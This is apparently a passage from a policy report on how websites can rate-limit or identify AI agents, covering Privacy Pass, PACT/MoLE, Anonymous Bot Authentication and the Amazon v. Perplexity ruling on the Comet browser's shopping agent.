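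The Cambridge figures are for phone numbers rather than identity documents. A rule that tied each agent to a passport would raise the price of an account above those figures, by an unknown amount.

An agent can also produce far more activity than a human commenter. The most active group in Cho and Kim's study posted more than 15 times a month, a number an agent could reach in a minute. A verified agent account could make thousands of bookings before anyone looked at the name attached to it, so a duty to identify the principal would also need a rate limit.

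A rule requiring agents to identify their operators would probably also be easier to evade than South Korea's real-name rule. Korean users had to change a country setting or move to a foreign site, while an operator could leave its agent's requests unsigned and pass the agent off as a person. The agent rule would therefore mainly bind operators that already cooperate.

China may provide closer evidence. In June 2026 its market regulator published a national standard that includes identity codes for AI agents (Cao, 2026). *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* describes a unified system for managing agents' identities but doesn't mention tying each code to a named person.

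An identity rule for agents could do less harm than the Korean rule by creating fewer copies of people's data. The Korean rule required each large site to keep its own identity records. A commercial agent's operator usually has its customer's name and card details already, so a law could leave the data there and let sites request it only after something goes wrong. But the operator's copy would be more valuable to attackers, because it may be stored with the agent's transcripts. A restaurant that only wants to cap bookings doesn't need the customer's name at all, and PACT and Anonymous Bot Authentication are attempts to set such a cap without it.

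## PACT and Anonymous Bot Authentication: limiting visitors without identifying them

A restaurant that wants to cap bookings only needs to know whether a visitor has reached the cap. Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, already lets visitors prove an almost equally narrow fact, such as having solved a CAPTCHA. According to Mozilla, it was originally meant to help users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses. Tor users share their visible addresses with others on the network, including abusers, so sites behind Cloudflare kept showing them CAPTCHAs. With Privacy Pass, they could solve one CAPTCHA, receive a batch of tokens and use one at each later site. Nobody could connect a token to the CAPTCHA it came from.

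### How Privacy Pass hides where a token came from

A token is a random number with a signature. The issuer signs the number without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature (the library's sealed envelope in the first section). The example below uses small numbers and leaves out the extra protections that real systems add. Every result is the remainder after division by 55.

1. The browser picks the token number 8 and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 8 by 2³ to get 64, which leaves 9, and sends 9 to the issuer.
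2. The issuer raises 9 to its private power, 27, which leaves 4, and sends back 4.
3. The browser divides 4 by the blinding number and gets 2. Its token is the pair (8, 2).
4. The browser gives the pair to a website, which raises 2 to the issuer's public power, 3. The result is 8, so the signature is valid. The site then checks that nobody has spent the number 8 there before.

The issuer has seen 9 and 4, while the site has seen 8 and 2. They can't link these pairs by comparing records, because many other token numbers, each with its own blinding number, would also have produced a 9. In general, the browser sends m·r^e and the issuer returns (m·r^e)^d, which equals m^d·r. The browser then divides by r to get m^d, the issuer's signature on m, which the issuer never saw. Real systems replace 55 with a number of more than 600 digits, so that nobody can in practice work out the private power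 from the public one.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how an AI company could use such tokens to limit how many requests each customer makes. The company behind the restaurant-booking agent would let each logged-in diner collect, say, 100 tokens an hour, and a restaurant would take one token per request. The restaurant could limit a single diner without learning who they were or blocking the company's other customers. If the company handed out too many tokens, the issuer could stop trusting it.

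Cloudflare already handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their users' IP addresses. But single-use tokens are awkward for agents. Issuing one takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, so a million requests would need about 500 megabytes. An agent also can't safely spend the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare lists and see that they had the same visitor. A batch of 100 tokens therefore has to cover every site the agent visits. Nobody can cancel individual tokens either, so if an agent starts attacking a site after its second request, the other 98 tokens still work.

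### Credentials with a hidden balance

Cloudflare is helping to develop two replacements. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC), a visitor obtains one credential and derives a fixed number of tokens from it for each site. This reduces traffic and gives each site its own limit, but the limit can't change afterwards.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) solve that problem with a balance that the site can change but not read. Suppose a credential holds 20 credits and a search for a free table uses one. The browser submits the credential with a proof that it contains at least one credit. The site can check the proof without learning whether the balance is 1 or 20. It then returns a fresh credential with the new balance, which it won't recognise the next time the browser submits it.

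The old credential is now used up, so the visitor needs a new one to keep access. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains that a site can end a visitor's access by not sending the new credential. Using up the old credential also prevents a visitor from using it in many places at once.

The hidden balance can also reflect a pattern that the site can't see. If each failed login uses up one credit, a person who mistypes a password twice barely notices. Someone trying stolen passwords runs out of credits after 20 failures, even though the site never learns that the same visitor made them all.

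### How PACT works

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. Mozilla published the technical design, written by its cryptography engineer Dennis Jackson. Mozilla's simpler explanation, *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so limiting how much each visitor can do is enough.

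Sites now ask for an email address or a phone number to stop people from using false identities to get around a limit, but this also lets the sites track visitors. PACT would let a company that already has a relationship with a person, such as a subscription, vouch for that person on other sites. Mozilla's example is a VPN, a paid service that hides its users' IP addresses. Many sites block all of a VPN's customers because some are abusive. If the VPN vouched for each subscriber, sites could limit them individually.

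For a diner who subscribes to a newspaper, a booking would work like this (the numbers of credits are invented):

1. The diner logs in to the newspaper's site. The newspaper acts as an Anchor, PACT's name for a vouching party, and gives the diner's browser an Endorsement. This is a token of the Privacy Pass kind.
2. The diner later visits a booking site. The site's Moderator, which manages its rate limit, tells the browser which Anchors it trusts.
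3. The browser proves that it has an Endorsement from one of those Anchors, without revealing which. The Moderator accepts it, makes sure nobody can use it there again, and issues a Credential with 20 credits.
4. The diner books a table, which costs five credits. The browser presents the Credential and the Moderator learns only that the balance is high enough.
5. The Moderator returns an updated Credential. It can add credits for normal behaviour, deduct more for suspicious behaviour or return nothing.

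Mozilla expects most sites to be their own Moderators, but several sites can share one. All this would happen in the background, and a browser without a suitable Endorsement could still get a Credential through a CAPTCHA or a login.

PACT handles bursts of bookings well but is poorly suited to dealing with no-shows. The restaurant learns on Friday evening that nobody came, but the Moderator sent back the updated Credential days earlier and can't recognise it on the next visit, so any penalty has to come while the diner is still on the site. A booking site could instead deduct 15 credits for every booking and give diners who turn up a code that restores the credits. This would work much like a cash deposit, except that the restaurant still wouldn't be paid for its empty tables.

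Cloudflare's announcement described PACT as a way to prove that "a human is in the loop", but the design proves less than that. A newspaper subscription shows only that somebody paid for it, and one person can have several subscriptions, email accounts and phone numbers. World ID tries to limit each person to one credential, but PACT has no such limit.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier are bringing PACT's design to the IETF under the name MoLE. Their *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026) gives a formula for how many requests an abuser can make. An abuser who can make X requests before losing a Credential and holds E Endorsements can make X × E requests in total. For example, a diner who can book two tables per Credential and has Endorsements from a newspaper, a VPN and an email provider can book six. Anchors therefore have to ration Endorsements, and a Moderator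 has to choose Anchors that cover most honest visitors without giving each visitor many separate Endorsements.

### Why the Anchor has to stay hidden

If the booking site could see who had vouched for the diner, it would learn where else the diner has an account. An account with a newspaper might reveal the diner's politics, and one with a clinic or a dating site could reveal much more. A list of Anchors would also work as a fingerprint. With 20 possible Anchors there are about a million combinations (2^20), so an unusual combination could identify the diner without a name or a cookie.

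Even the fact that somebody has vouched for a visitor can reveal something about them. In the minutes of *Private Proof API*, a discussion among W3C TAG reviewers at the web's main standards body, one participant observed that sites had learned from Apple's tokens that the "person has bought an Apple device".

In step 3, the browser therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof that covers all the Moderator's trusted Anchors. The newspaper and the booking site can't trace the Endorsement even if they share their records. Schlesinger and colleagues also want this privacy to hold up against future quantum computers, because someone could record the exchanges today and decode them later.

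The proof hides less if the list is short, and nothing if the list contains only one Anchor. A dishonest Moderator could also send each visitor a slightly different list and recognise the visitor by that list later. Schlesinger and colleagues want browser makers to check that everyone gets the same list.

Timing and IP addresses can also make visitors recognisable. If a browser obtains a Credential and presents it a second later, the Moderator can guess that the two events are linked. If the diner always connects from the same home IP address, the booking site can recognise that address despite the cryptography.

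### Why the weakest Anchor sets the starting access

Because the Moderator can't tell Anchors apart, it has to give every new Credential the same balance. Suppose it trusts a bank, where a fake account costs an attacker $50, and a free email service, where one costs ten cents (both prices are invented). The Moderator might want to give bank customers 200 requests and email users 20, but the difference would show which kind of Anchor each visitor used. If it gave everyone 200, attackers would get 200 requests for ten cents. Mozilla concludes that in practice the starting balance has to suit the weakest Anchor, which here means 20 requests.

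Visitors can earn more through good behaviour, so a low starting balance mostly affects people who are new to a site. For a site that people visit once, such as that of a restaurant in a holiday town, the starting balance may be all that matters. The Moderator could drop the email service and raise the balance, but this would shut out anyone with no other Anchor.

Hiding the Anchor also makes a bad one hard to find. An Anchor might vouch for anyone who pays, or someone might steal its key and produce unlimited Endorsements. The Moderator would see more abuse without knowing which Anchor was responsible. Mozilla proposes to solve this with Prio, a system for adding up private data. Roughly, each browser would split the name of its Anchor into two pieces, each meaningless alone, and send them to two separate organisations. Neither could tell which Anchor a given visitor used, but their combined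 totals would show how much abuse came through each Anchor.

An open system needs this feedback, because a cautious Moderator that can't test a new Anchor will accept only well-known ones. But in Schlesinger and colleagues' July text, the feedback section contains only a "TODO" note.

### Two ways for agents to take part

An agent can carry its user's Credential. The booking site then gives the agent as much access as it would give the diner, and the diner loses credits if the agent misbehaves. Schlesinger and colleagues note that the Credential doesn't show whether the agent or the diner is visiting. The site may be able to tell from the speed of the requests, but it doesn't need to, since both draw on the same balance.

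That gives diners a reason to choose a careful agent. It also lets an attacker who hijacks the agent through prompt injection use up the diner's good standing. If many sites share a Moderator, the diner may lose access to all of them. The diner has no simple way to complain, because the Moderator can't look up what happened on earlier visits.

Alternatively, the agent's operator can become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. A site that distrusts the operator can leave it off its list of Anchors. If the site wants to admit agents under different rules from people, it needs a separate list of Anchors for them, because with a mixed list it couldn't tell whether an agent's operator or a newspaper had vouched for a visitor. Manic (2026) points out in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites have never before had to check separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent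 is allowed.

Neither arrangement would have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia, because Anthropic's agent submitted the form once, and every sensible rate limit allows one submission.

### How Anonymous Bot Authentication works

PACT's designers began with people and their browsers. Rescorla and Barnes apply the same tools to bots that say they are bots, such as crawlers. Under Web Bot Auth, these bots would sign their requests, so a site would know whose they were. Under Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA), the site learns only that the bot belongs to an approved group.

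In the July 2026 version by Rescorla and Barnes, a small company with a price-comparison bot would first register with an Anchor. The Anchor publishes its conditions, such as requiring a bot's operator to be a registered company, own a domain name or pay $100. If the company meets them, the Anchor signs an Endorsement.

When the bot first visits a shop's site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid Endorsement from this Anchor. It also sends a nullifier for the Moderator's domain name and the current period, so it can redeem the Endorsement only once per period at each shop.

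The shop's Moderator then issues a Credential with a usage limit, and the bot uses it for its next requests. The bot could instead send a full zero-knowledge proof every time, but such proofs need far more computing and traffic than a Credential. With the Credential, one proof is enough for many requests.

Unlike in PACT, the shop normally learns which Anchor vouched for the bot. It can avoid the weakest-Anchor problem by giving a high limit to bots from an Anchor that vets large crawlers and a low limit to bots from one that accepts anybody. Knowing the Anchor reveals less about a company's bot than it would about a diner. Rescorla and Barnes say a Moderator could also make equivalent Anchors indistinguishable, but it would then have to give their bots the same limit.

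The same Endorsement works at any number of Moderators, which suits a crawler that visits thousands of sites. One of MoLE's own protocols instead requires a new Endorsement for each Moderator, which gives the Anchor tighter control but means the bot must constantly request more. Rescorla and Barnes noticed an unresolved flaw in the reusable kind. MoLE's version of the nullifier doesn't seem to include the Moderator's identity, which could prevent a bot from using the same Endorsement at a second site.

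### What a site gives up

Rescorla and Barnes checked ABA against Nottingham's list of purposes for identifying bots. They deliberately leave some of those purposes unserved because they don't want sites to be able to single out individual bots.

| What the site wants to do | Whether ABA allows it |
|---|---|
| Cap each bot's requests | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as being non-profit | Yes, if an Anchor checks the condition |
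| Show bots different content from people | Possibly, if Anchors for bots and people are separate |
| Block or admit one named bot | No |
| Audit how a particular bot behaves over time | No |
| Recognise a security scanner that the site has hired | No |

A site could still cut off an anonymous bot that misbehaves, for example by not renewing its Credential. But the bot can redeem its Endorsement again when the next period begins, so if periods last a day, the ban lasts at most a day. The site can't blocklist the bot's nullifier, because the nullifier changes each period and nothing links a bad request to the nullifier that came before it.

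Under ABA, a shop can't single out Consumer Reports' price-checking bot, but it may be able to show every bot the same misleading price. The bot would then need to look like an ordinary shopper, which ABA doesn't help with. The protection is also weak if the bot always uses the same IP address, as a small operator's bot on a rented server may well do.

Under ABA, the power to block a named bot moves to the Anchor, which knows whom it has registered and can refuse to endorse them again. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a company that hosts or protects many sites could run its own Anchor. A bot the company turned away would lose access to many of those sites at once.

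### What it costs to exceed the limit

A scraper that wants a million pages a day from a site that allows 200 requests per credential per day needs 5,000 credentials. These would cost $1,250 at $0.25 each, or $25,000 at $5 each. Both prices are illustrative, since no market for these credentials exists yet, but they are close to the cost of one phone verification in the United States and Japan, respectively.

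In general, making R requests costs (R/L) × p, where L is the number of requests allowed per credential and p is the price of a credential. The site chooses L, and the Anchor's checks largely determine p.

| Daily requests per credential | Credentials for a million requests | Cost at $0.25 each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | $1,250 | $25,000 |
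| 1,000 | 1,000 | $250 | $5,000 |

A site can make scraping four times as expensive by cutting the limit from 200 to 50, even if no Anchor checks more carefully. But an honest agent comparing 60 products would then reach the limit before it finished.

The costs in the table also deter scrapers less than they appear to, because under ABA a scraper can reuse the same Endorsements the next day. If they last a month, $1,250 buys 30 million pages at 0.004 cents each, and $25,000 buys the same number at 0.08 cents each. The scraper can also take a million pages a day from every other site that trusts the same Anchor, at no extra cost. Few kinds of scraped page are worth less than these per-page costs, so such a limit is better at keeping casual bots from overloading a server than at stopping a business that makes money from the data.

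Limits work better against attackers trying stolen passwords, because the site can count failed logins instead of pages. If one stolen password in a thousand works and each Credential allows 20 failures, an attacker uses about 50 Credentials per hijacked account, which cost $12.50 at the lower price and $250 at the higher one. An attacker who can sell the account for $20 would continue at the lower price but give up at the higher one, unless the Credentials renew cheaply.

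Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that bots can get around the limits in two ways. Where registration is easy and the checks are loose, one bot can register many times. Two bots that visit different sites can also pool their quotas, since each has an unused quota at the other's sites. They add that patterns such as credential stuffing are harder to detect when clients are anonymous, though a site can still look at IP addresses.

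Higher fees would deter more scrapers but also burden the small operators that ABA is meant to protect. If an Anchor charged $100 per Endorsement, a student with one bot would pay $100, which is a lot for a hobby. A scraper would pay $500,000 for 5,000 Endorsements, or about 0.14 cents a page if it used them every day for a year.

### Device attestation, the solution PACT's designers reject

Buying many devices is expensive, so hardware would make a good basis for a rate limit. In device attestation, a manufacturer builds an identifier and protected software into a device, and the owner can't change either. The manufacturer can use them to prove to a website what software the device is running. Attestation shows what kind of device sent a request, but not whether a person or an agent was using it.

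Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023, would have let sites check a visitor's device, operating system and browser. Mozilla objects that the company doing the checking would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and that each site could then have decided which browsers to admit. If sites had admitted only Chrome, Safari and a few others, a new browser would have had little chance of finding users.

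Apple's Private Access Tokens give sites less information. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), written by staff at Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare, proposed tokens that let a service limit access without tracking anyone. Apple deployed its version, which builds on Privacy Pass, in 2022. An Apple device receives a limited batch of tokens after a hardware check, and sites can't link the visits where it uses them.

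Mozilla credits Apple's system with showing that anonymous rate limits work, but objects that visitors need a device whose manufacturer controls what software may run on it. The system also protects privacy only if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the tokens don't work together to track people. That may be reasonable to assume when Apple picks a partner, but on an open web any company could do both jobs.

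### Would PACT create new gatekeepers?

The day after the announcement, rud.is (2026), a blogger who measures security across the internet, called PACT a new version of Web Environment Integrity. The blogger accepts the cryptography but objects that PACT has no rules about who may issue tokens. Google and Microsoft have accounts for huge numbers of people, and Cloudflare protects a large share of websites, so all three could gain if sites relied on a few big issuers.

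Cloudflare's analysis partly supports this charge. Two months before the announcement, the company wrote that a system could have only two of three properties, "decentralized, anonymous, accountable". It said that a system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs governance, rules and enforcement. Website certificates have these, but nothing equivalent exists for visitors. PACT's designers have published a protocol but have not yet said who would deal with an Anchor that cheats or a visitor whom every Anchor refuses.

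Schlesinger and colleagues reply that nobody has to appoint the issuers. Any site can become an Anchor, and each Moderator decides for itself which ones to trust. Once a Moderator has put both a small newspaper and Google on its list, it can't treat the newspaper's customers worse than Google's, because the Anchor stays hidden. They add that Privacy Pass encouraged concentration more, since many vouching parties had to agree to share one issuer.

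This is a good answer to the claim that PACT hands control to a fixed group, but it doesn't show that the small newspaper will get on the list. Without working feedback, a Moderator has little reason to risk adding it. Browser makers may also be an obstacle, because Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers should refuse to use an Anchor or a Moderator until enough people share it. The rule protects privacy, since an Endorsement held by only 50 people gives them little anonymity. But it also gives Chrome, Firefox and Edge a say over new Anchors and Moderators, which weakens Mozilla's claim that a site can adopt a new Anchor without coordinating with a dominant vendor.

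PACT's designers concede that larger Moderators have an advantage. A Moderator that covers 10,000 sites sees more of each kind of abuse, and its penalties hurt more because they apply on all of those sites. Mozilla compares this to the existing concentration among companies that sell bot protection, and says PACT can't reverse it.

Concentration is close to a design goal for ABA. Rescorla and Barnes want a bot to need only a few credentials for most of the web, and say this is easiest with a small number of Anchors. They would also accept many Anchors that follow a few common policies, as certificate authorities do.

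### When an optional token becomes compulsory

The blogger at rud.is worries even more about the same unraveling that threatens unsigned bots and people without a personhood credential. A token that at first only lets its holder skip a CAPTCHA could become necessary for using most of the web, without anyone having decided that it should. The likely losers include the Internet Archive, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers.

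Mozilla answers that a visitor without an Endorsement can fall back on CAPTCHAs, accounts and logins, so nobody would be worse off than today. But Mozilla also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If that is right, sites that use PACT will have good reason to abandon CAPTCHAs or make them much harder. Visitors without an Endorsement will then probably have to log in, which PACT was supposed to make unnecessary.

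The blogger also expects brokers to trade tokens, much as Adler and colleagues expect with personhood credentials. The obvious defence is to tie each Endorsement to a physical device, which would bring back the hardware checks that Mozilla wants to avoid. MoLE does not rule this out, since a phone maker could become an Anchor and a Moderator troubled by fake accounts could choose to trust only phone makers.

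The blogger would support a version of PACT with many independent issuers, a way to appeal refusals, a firm guarantee that visits stay unlinkable, and exceptions for research and archiving. Sites would also have to promise never to penalise visitors without a token. The first few conditions are realistic, but that promise would be very hard to enforce because outsiders can't see why a bot detector gave someone a low score. Schlesinger and colleagues don't try to prevent such penalties. They write that servers can already control access to their own resources, and that MoLE doesn't change this.

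### Where the proposals stand

PACT's design has developed quickly. Trouton (2025), a Google engineer, presented it to an anti-fraud group at the W3C, the web standards body, in December 2025. In May 2026, Cloudflare hosted a three-day workshop in London, where participants combined several proposals into one design. Schlesinger (2026) reported that their top priority was to reduce friction for users, and that they included AI agents in browsers among the software that should benefit.

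In June, rud.is correctly complained that PACT had no IETF draft. On 6 July, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier submitted a draft of MoLE's architecture. A companion paper, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), defines three kinds of Credential and two ways to present an Endorsement without revealing the Anchor. *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Jackson and Meunier, 2026) specifies how browsers and servers would exchange them. The IETF has also set up a mailing list for MoLE, outside any working group.

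These are all early texts by individuals rather than standards. Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis, and Manic reported at the end of July that PACT was not yet live. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* lets people try credit tokens, including cancelling them, but these are only one component of the system.

ABA is at a similar stage. Rescorla and Barnes published a first version in April 2026, then rebuilt it in July around MoLE's Anchors and Moderators. They warn that it hasn't yet had significant security analysis. The July version expires on 20 January 2027 and MoLE's architecture document on 7 January, unless new versions replace them. A restaurant that wants an anonymous signal before then can accept Apple's Private Access Tokens, which work only for customers with Apple devices.

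## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is responsible for an agent's visit to a website

A website that uses PACT can limit its visitors without knowing who they are. Amazon had nearly the opposite problem with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet's users logged in as themselves, so Amazon knew whose account each visitor was using, but Comet didn't identify when an agent was doing the shopping. Amazon wanted to know so that it could turn the agent away. It sued Perplexity in November 2025, and the courts had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity was visiting Amazon's website.

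### What Comet does on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer, much as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Perplexity released it in July 2025 to subscribers who paid $200 a month and made it free in October, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The appeal ruling in the case, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant shops. If a logged-in customer asks it to buy batteries, it works like this:

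1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it on the customer's computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The browser carries out the instruction, and Amazon receives another request from the customer's computer.

The cycle repeats until the Assistant has placed the order. Perplexity's servers guide it through the site but never contact Amazon themselves.

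Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, so its requests looked like those of a person using Chrome. Amazon called this a false identification. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, treats this as less serious, because other browsers built on Chrome's code, such as Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's string too. They do so because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string also mentions Mozilla and Safari, for similar historical reasons.

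This explains why a new browser would use Chrome's string, but not why Perplexity kept the agent hidden after Amazon objected. Comet could have sent Chrome's string while a person was browsing and a different one while the Assistant was working. According to PPC Land, Amazon says in its complaint that other browsers with agents use distinct identifiers.

### Amazon's demand and the injunction

The dispute began before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet instead placed orders through the customers' own accounts, which made Perplexity much harder to sue.

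Amazon noticed the Assistant in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the Assistant. According to Kaba, within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string at that point.

In a letter of 31 October, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do. The last demand mattered most commercially, because Amazon could use the identification to refuse the Assistant altogether. Amazon said it was protecting its customers, because the Assistant might miss a better price or delivery option and was vulnerable to prompt injection.

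Amazon also had a financial interest, because many of its search results are advertisements, which an agent can ignore. PPC Land reports that Amazon's advertising business took in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, while Amazon argued that Perplexity was trespassing and that using "code rather than a lockpick" made this no less unlawful.

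Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the part of the CFAA that mattered here, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do,
- thereby obtained information,
- obtained it from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer used in interstate commerce,
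- and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

District judge Maxine Chesney thought Amazon was likely to succeed, and on 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit had held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

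Chesney also found that Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost well above $5,000. She expected the harm to continue, because Perplexity had made clear that it wouldn't stop voluntarily. Her order would have kept Comet's agents out of customers' accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity asked her to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, in case the order later proved wrong, and she refused.

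The injunction never took effect. Chesney suspended it for a week to give Perplexity time to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, threw out the injunction. Chesney had concentrated on whether the customer's permission was enough without Amazon's. The appeal judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, and their answer meant they did not need to decide the permission question.

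The judges started with the word "access", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 2021 as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation such as a company, so the Assistant, as a tool, could not be the one accessing Amazon. The judges therefore had to decide whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's servers.

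The judges decided that the customer was responsible for the Assistant's visit to Amazon's website. The customer's browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions. The judges held that Perplexity's activities alone didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers, but said the result might be different if new evidence showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough.

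The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the same words in the CFAA also define a crime. If Perplexity's access to Amazon's site was a crime, a customer who had asked it to buy batteries might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

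They also had to explain why *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case. They wrote that the court there had assumed the company accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on permission. This distinction is fair, but it leaves *Power Ventures* in force, so Amazon could still use it against an operator that does access a site.

### Each side's best argument

Amazon's strongest argument, which its lawyer made at the June hearing, is that the customer can't be the only one accessing Amazon. If someone cuts the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer, the shopping stops even though the customer is still sitting there.

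Educated Guesswork replies that this depends on a design choice. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer, and the agent would then work without the connection. Amazon would probably be just as unhappy with that version, so where the model runs is a poor guide to what Amazon objects to. Even so, Perplexity's servers currently choose the steps.

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at Amazon's checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. The comparison works well for the path the data takes, but it is weaker on judgement, because Safari doesn't choose what to buy. The judges noted that Comet's Assistant did more than passively collect data.

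Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the hearing, in which the user is "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news story carried by Stockopedia. The final ruling instead treats the customer as keeping the key and using it with help. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the rule of lenity probably supports the result better than the technical details do.

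The judges are less convincing on the California law. That law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, which seems a reasonable description of a company whose servers send instructions for each click. The judges accepted that the state's definition might be broader, but concluded briefly that the customer was still the one accessing Amazon or causing the access.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its expert could not fully reproduce the security risks, according to Perplexity. Only one example in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

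The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting the result, praised the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA against developers of useful tools. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) also preferred the ruling to Chesney's decision, but warned that Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

### The refusal to reconsider

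On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then had until 9 December, under the usual 90-day limit, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

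The lawsuit isn't over. When a court rules on a preliminary injunction, it estimates who is likely to win. The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon can look for evidence that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the first record showed.

### What Amazon and other sites can still try

The judges wrote that they weren't creating a new legal regime for agents. They ruled only on what access means for this agent, on this evidence, so sites still have several other options.

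| What a site could do | Whom it would affect | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Close or suspend the customer's account | The user | Still possible under the site's terms |
| Sue the customer for breaking those terms | The user | Still possible, though expensive for each customer |
| Sue the operator on other grounds, such as a tort (a civil wrong) | The operator | Undecided |
| Detect and block the agent | Both | The ruling doesn't require sites to admit agents |
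| Bring a CFAA claim against an operator whose own machines visit the site | The operator | Undecided |
| Bring a similar case elsewhere in the US | The operator | Other federal appeals courts may disagree |

To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had agreed to Amazon's terms or had some other duty to obey them. Amazon's customers agree to the terms when they open accounts, but this doesn't automatically bind the maker of their browser. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity encourages customers to break their agreements. The judges didn't consider either theory.

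Such claims have succeeded before. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* from 2007. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and routed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software. Goldman asks whether Amazon might likewise win on other grounds, or whether the new ruling means Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers.

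The Assistant is difficult to block without the identification that Amazon demanded, because it shares the customer's login and IP address. The law on evading such a block is also unsettled. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that Amazon's block was a contract term written in code, because it rejected the customer's choice of software while the customer's password remained valid. But he acknowledges that the Supreme Court has left open whether such limits count under the CFAA.

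### Agents on the operator's own servers

The ruling helps Perplexity because the browser runs on the customer's machine. Many agents run elsewhere. Wu notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. If a restaurant-booking agent runs in its operator's data centre, the operator's machines contact the restaurant directly, and the restaurant has a better argument that the operator is the visitor. Perplexity's earlier practice of ordering through accounts it managed would probably have been easier to challenge for the same reason.

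This gives operators a legal reason to run agents in users' browsers, where sites have the most trouble recognising them. Running them there also helps privacy, because the customer's password can stay on the customer's machine. But it would be odd if an operator could avoid responsibility just by moving some of its software onto that machine.

Educated Guesswork gives an extreme hypothetical example in which a company stops using the model's decisions and sends its own commands to a user's browser, including commands unrelated to the user's request. The traffic would still come from the user's computer, but most people would say the company was visiting the site, much as they would if it had rented the user's internet connection.

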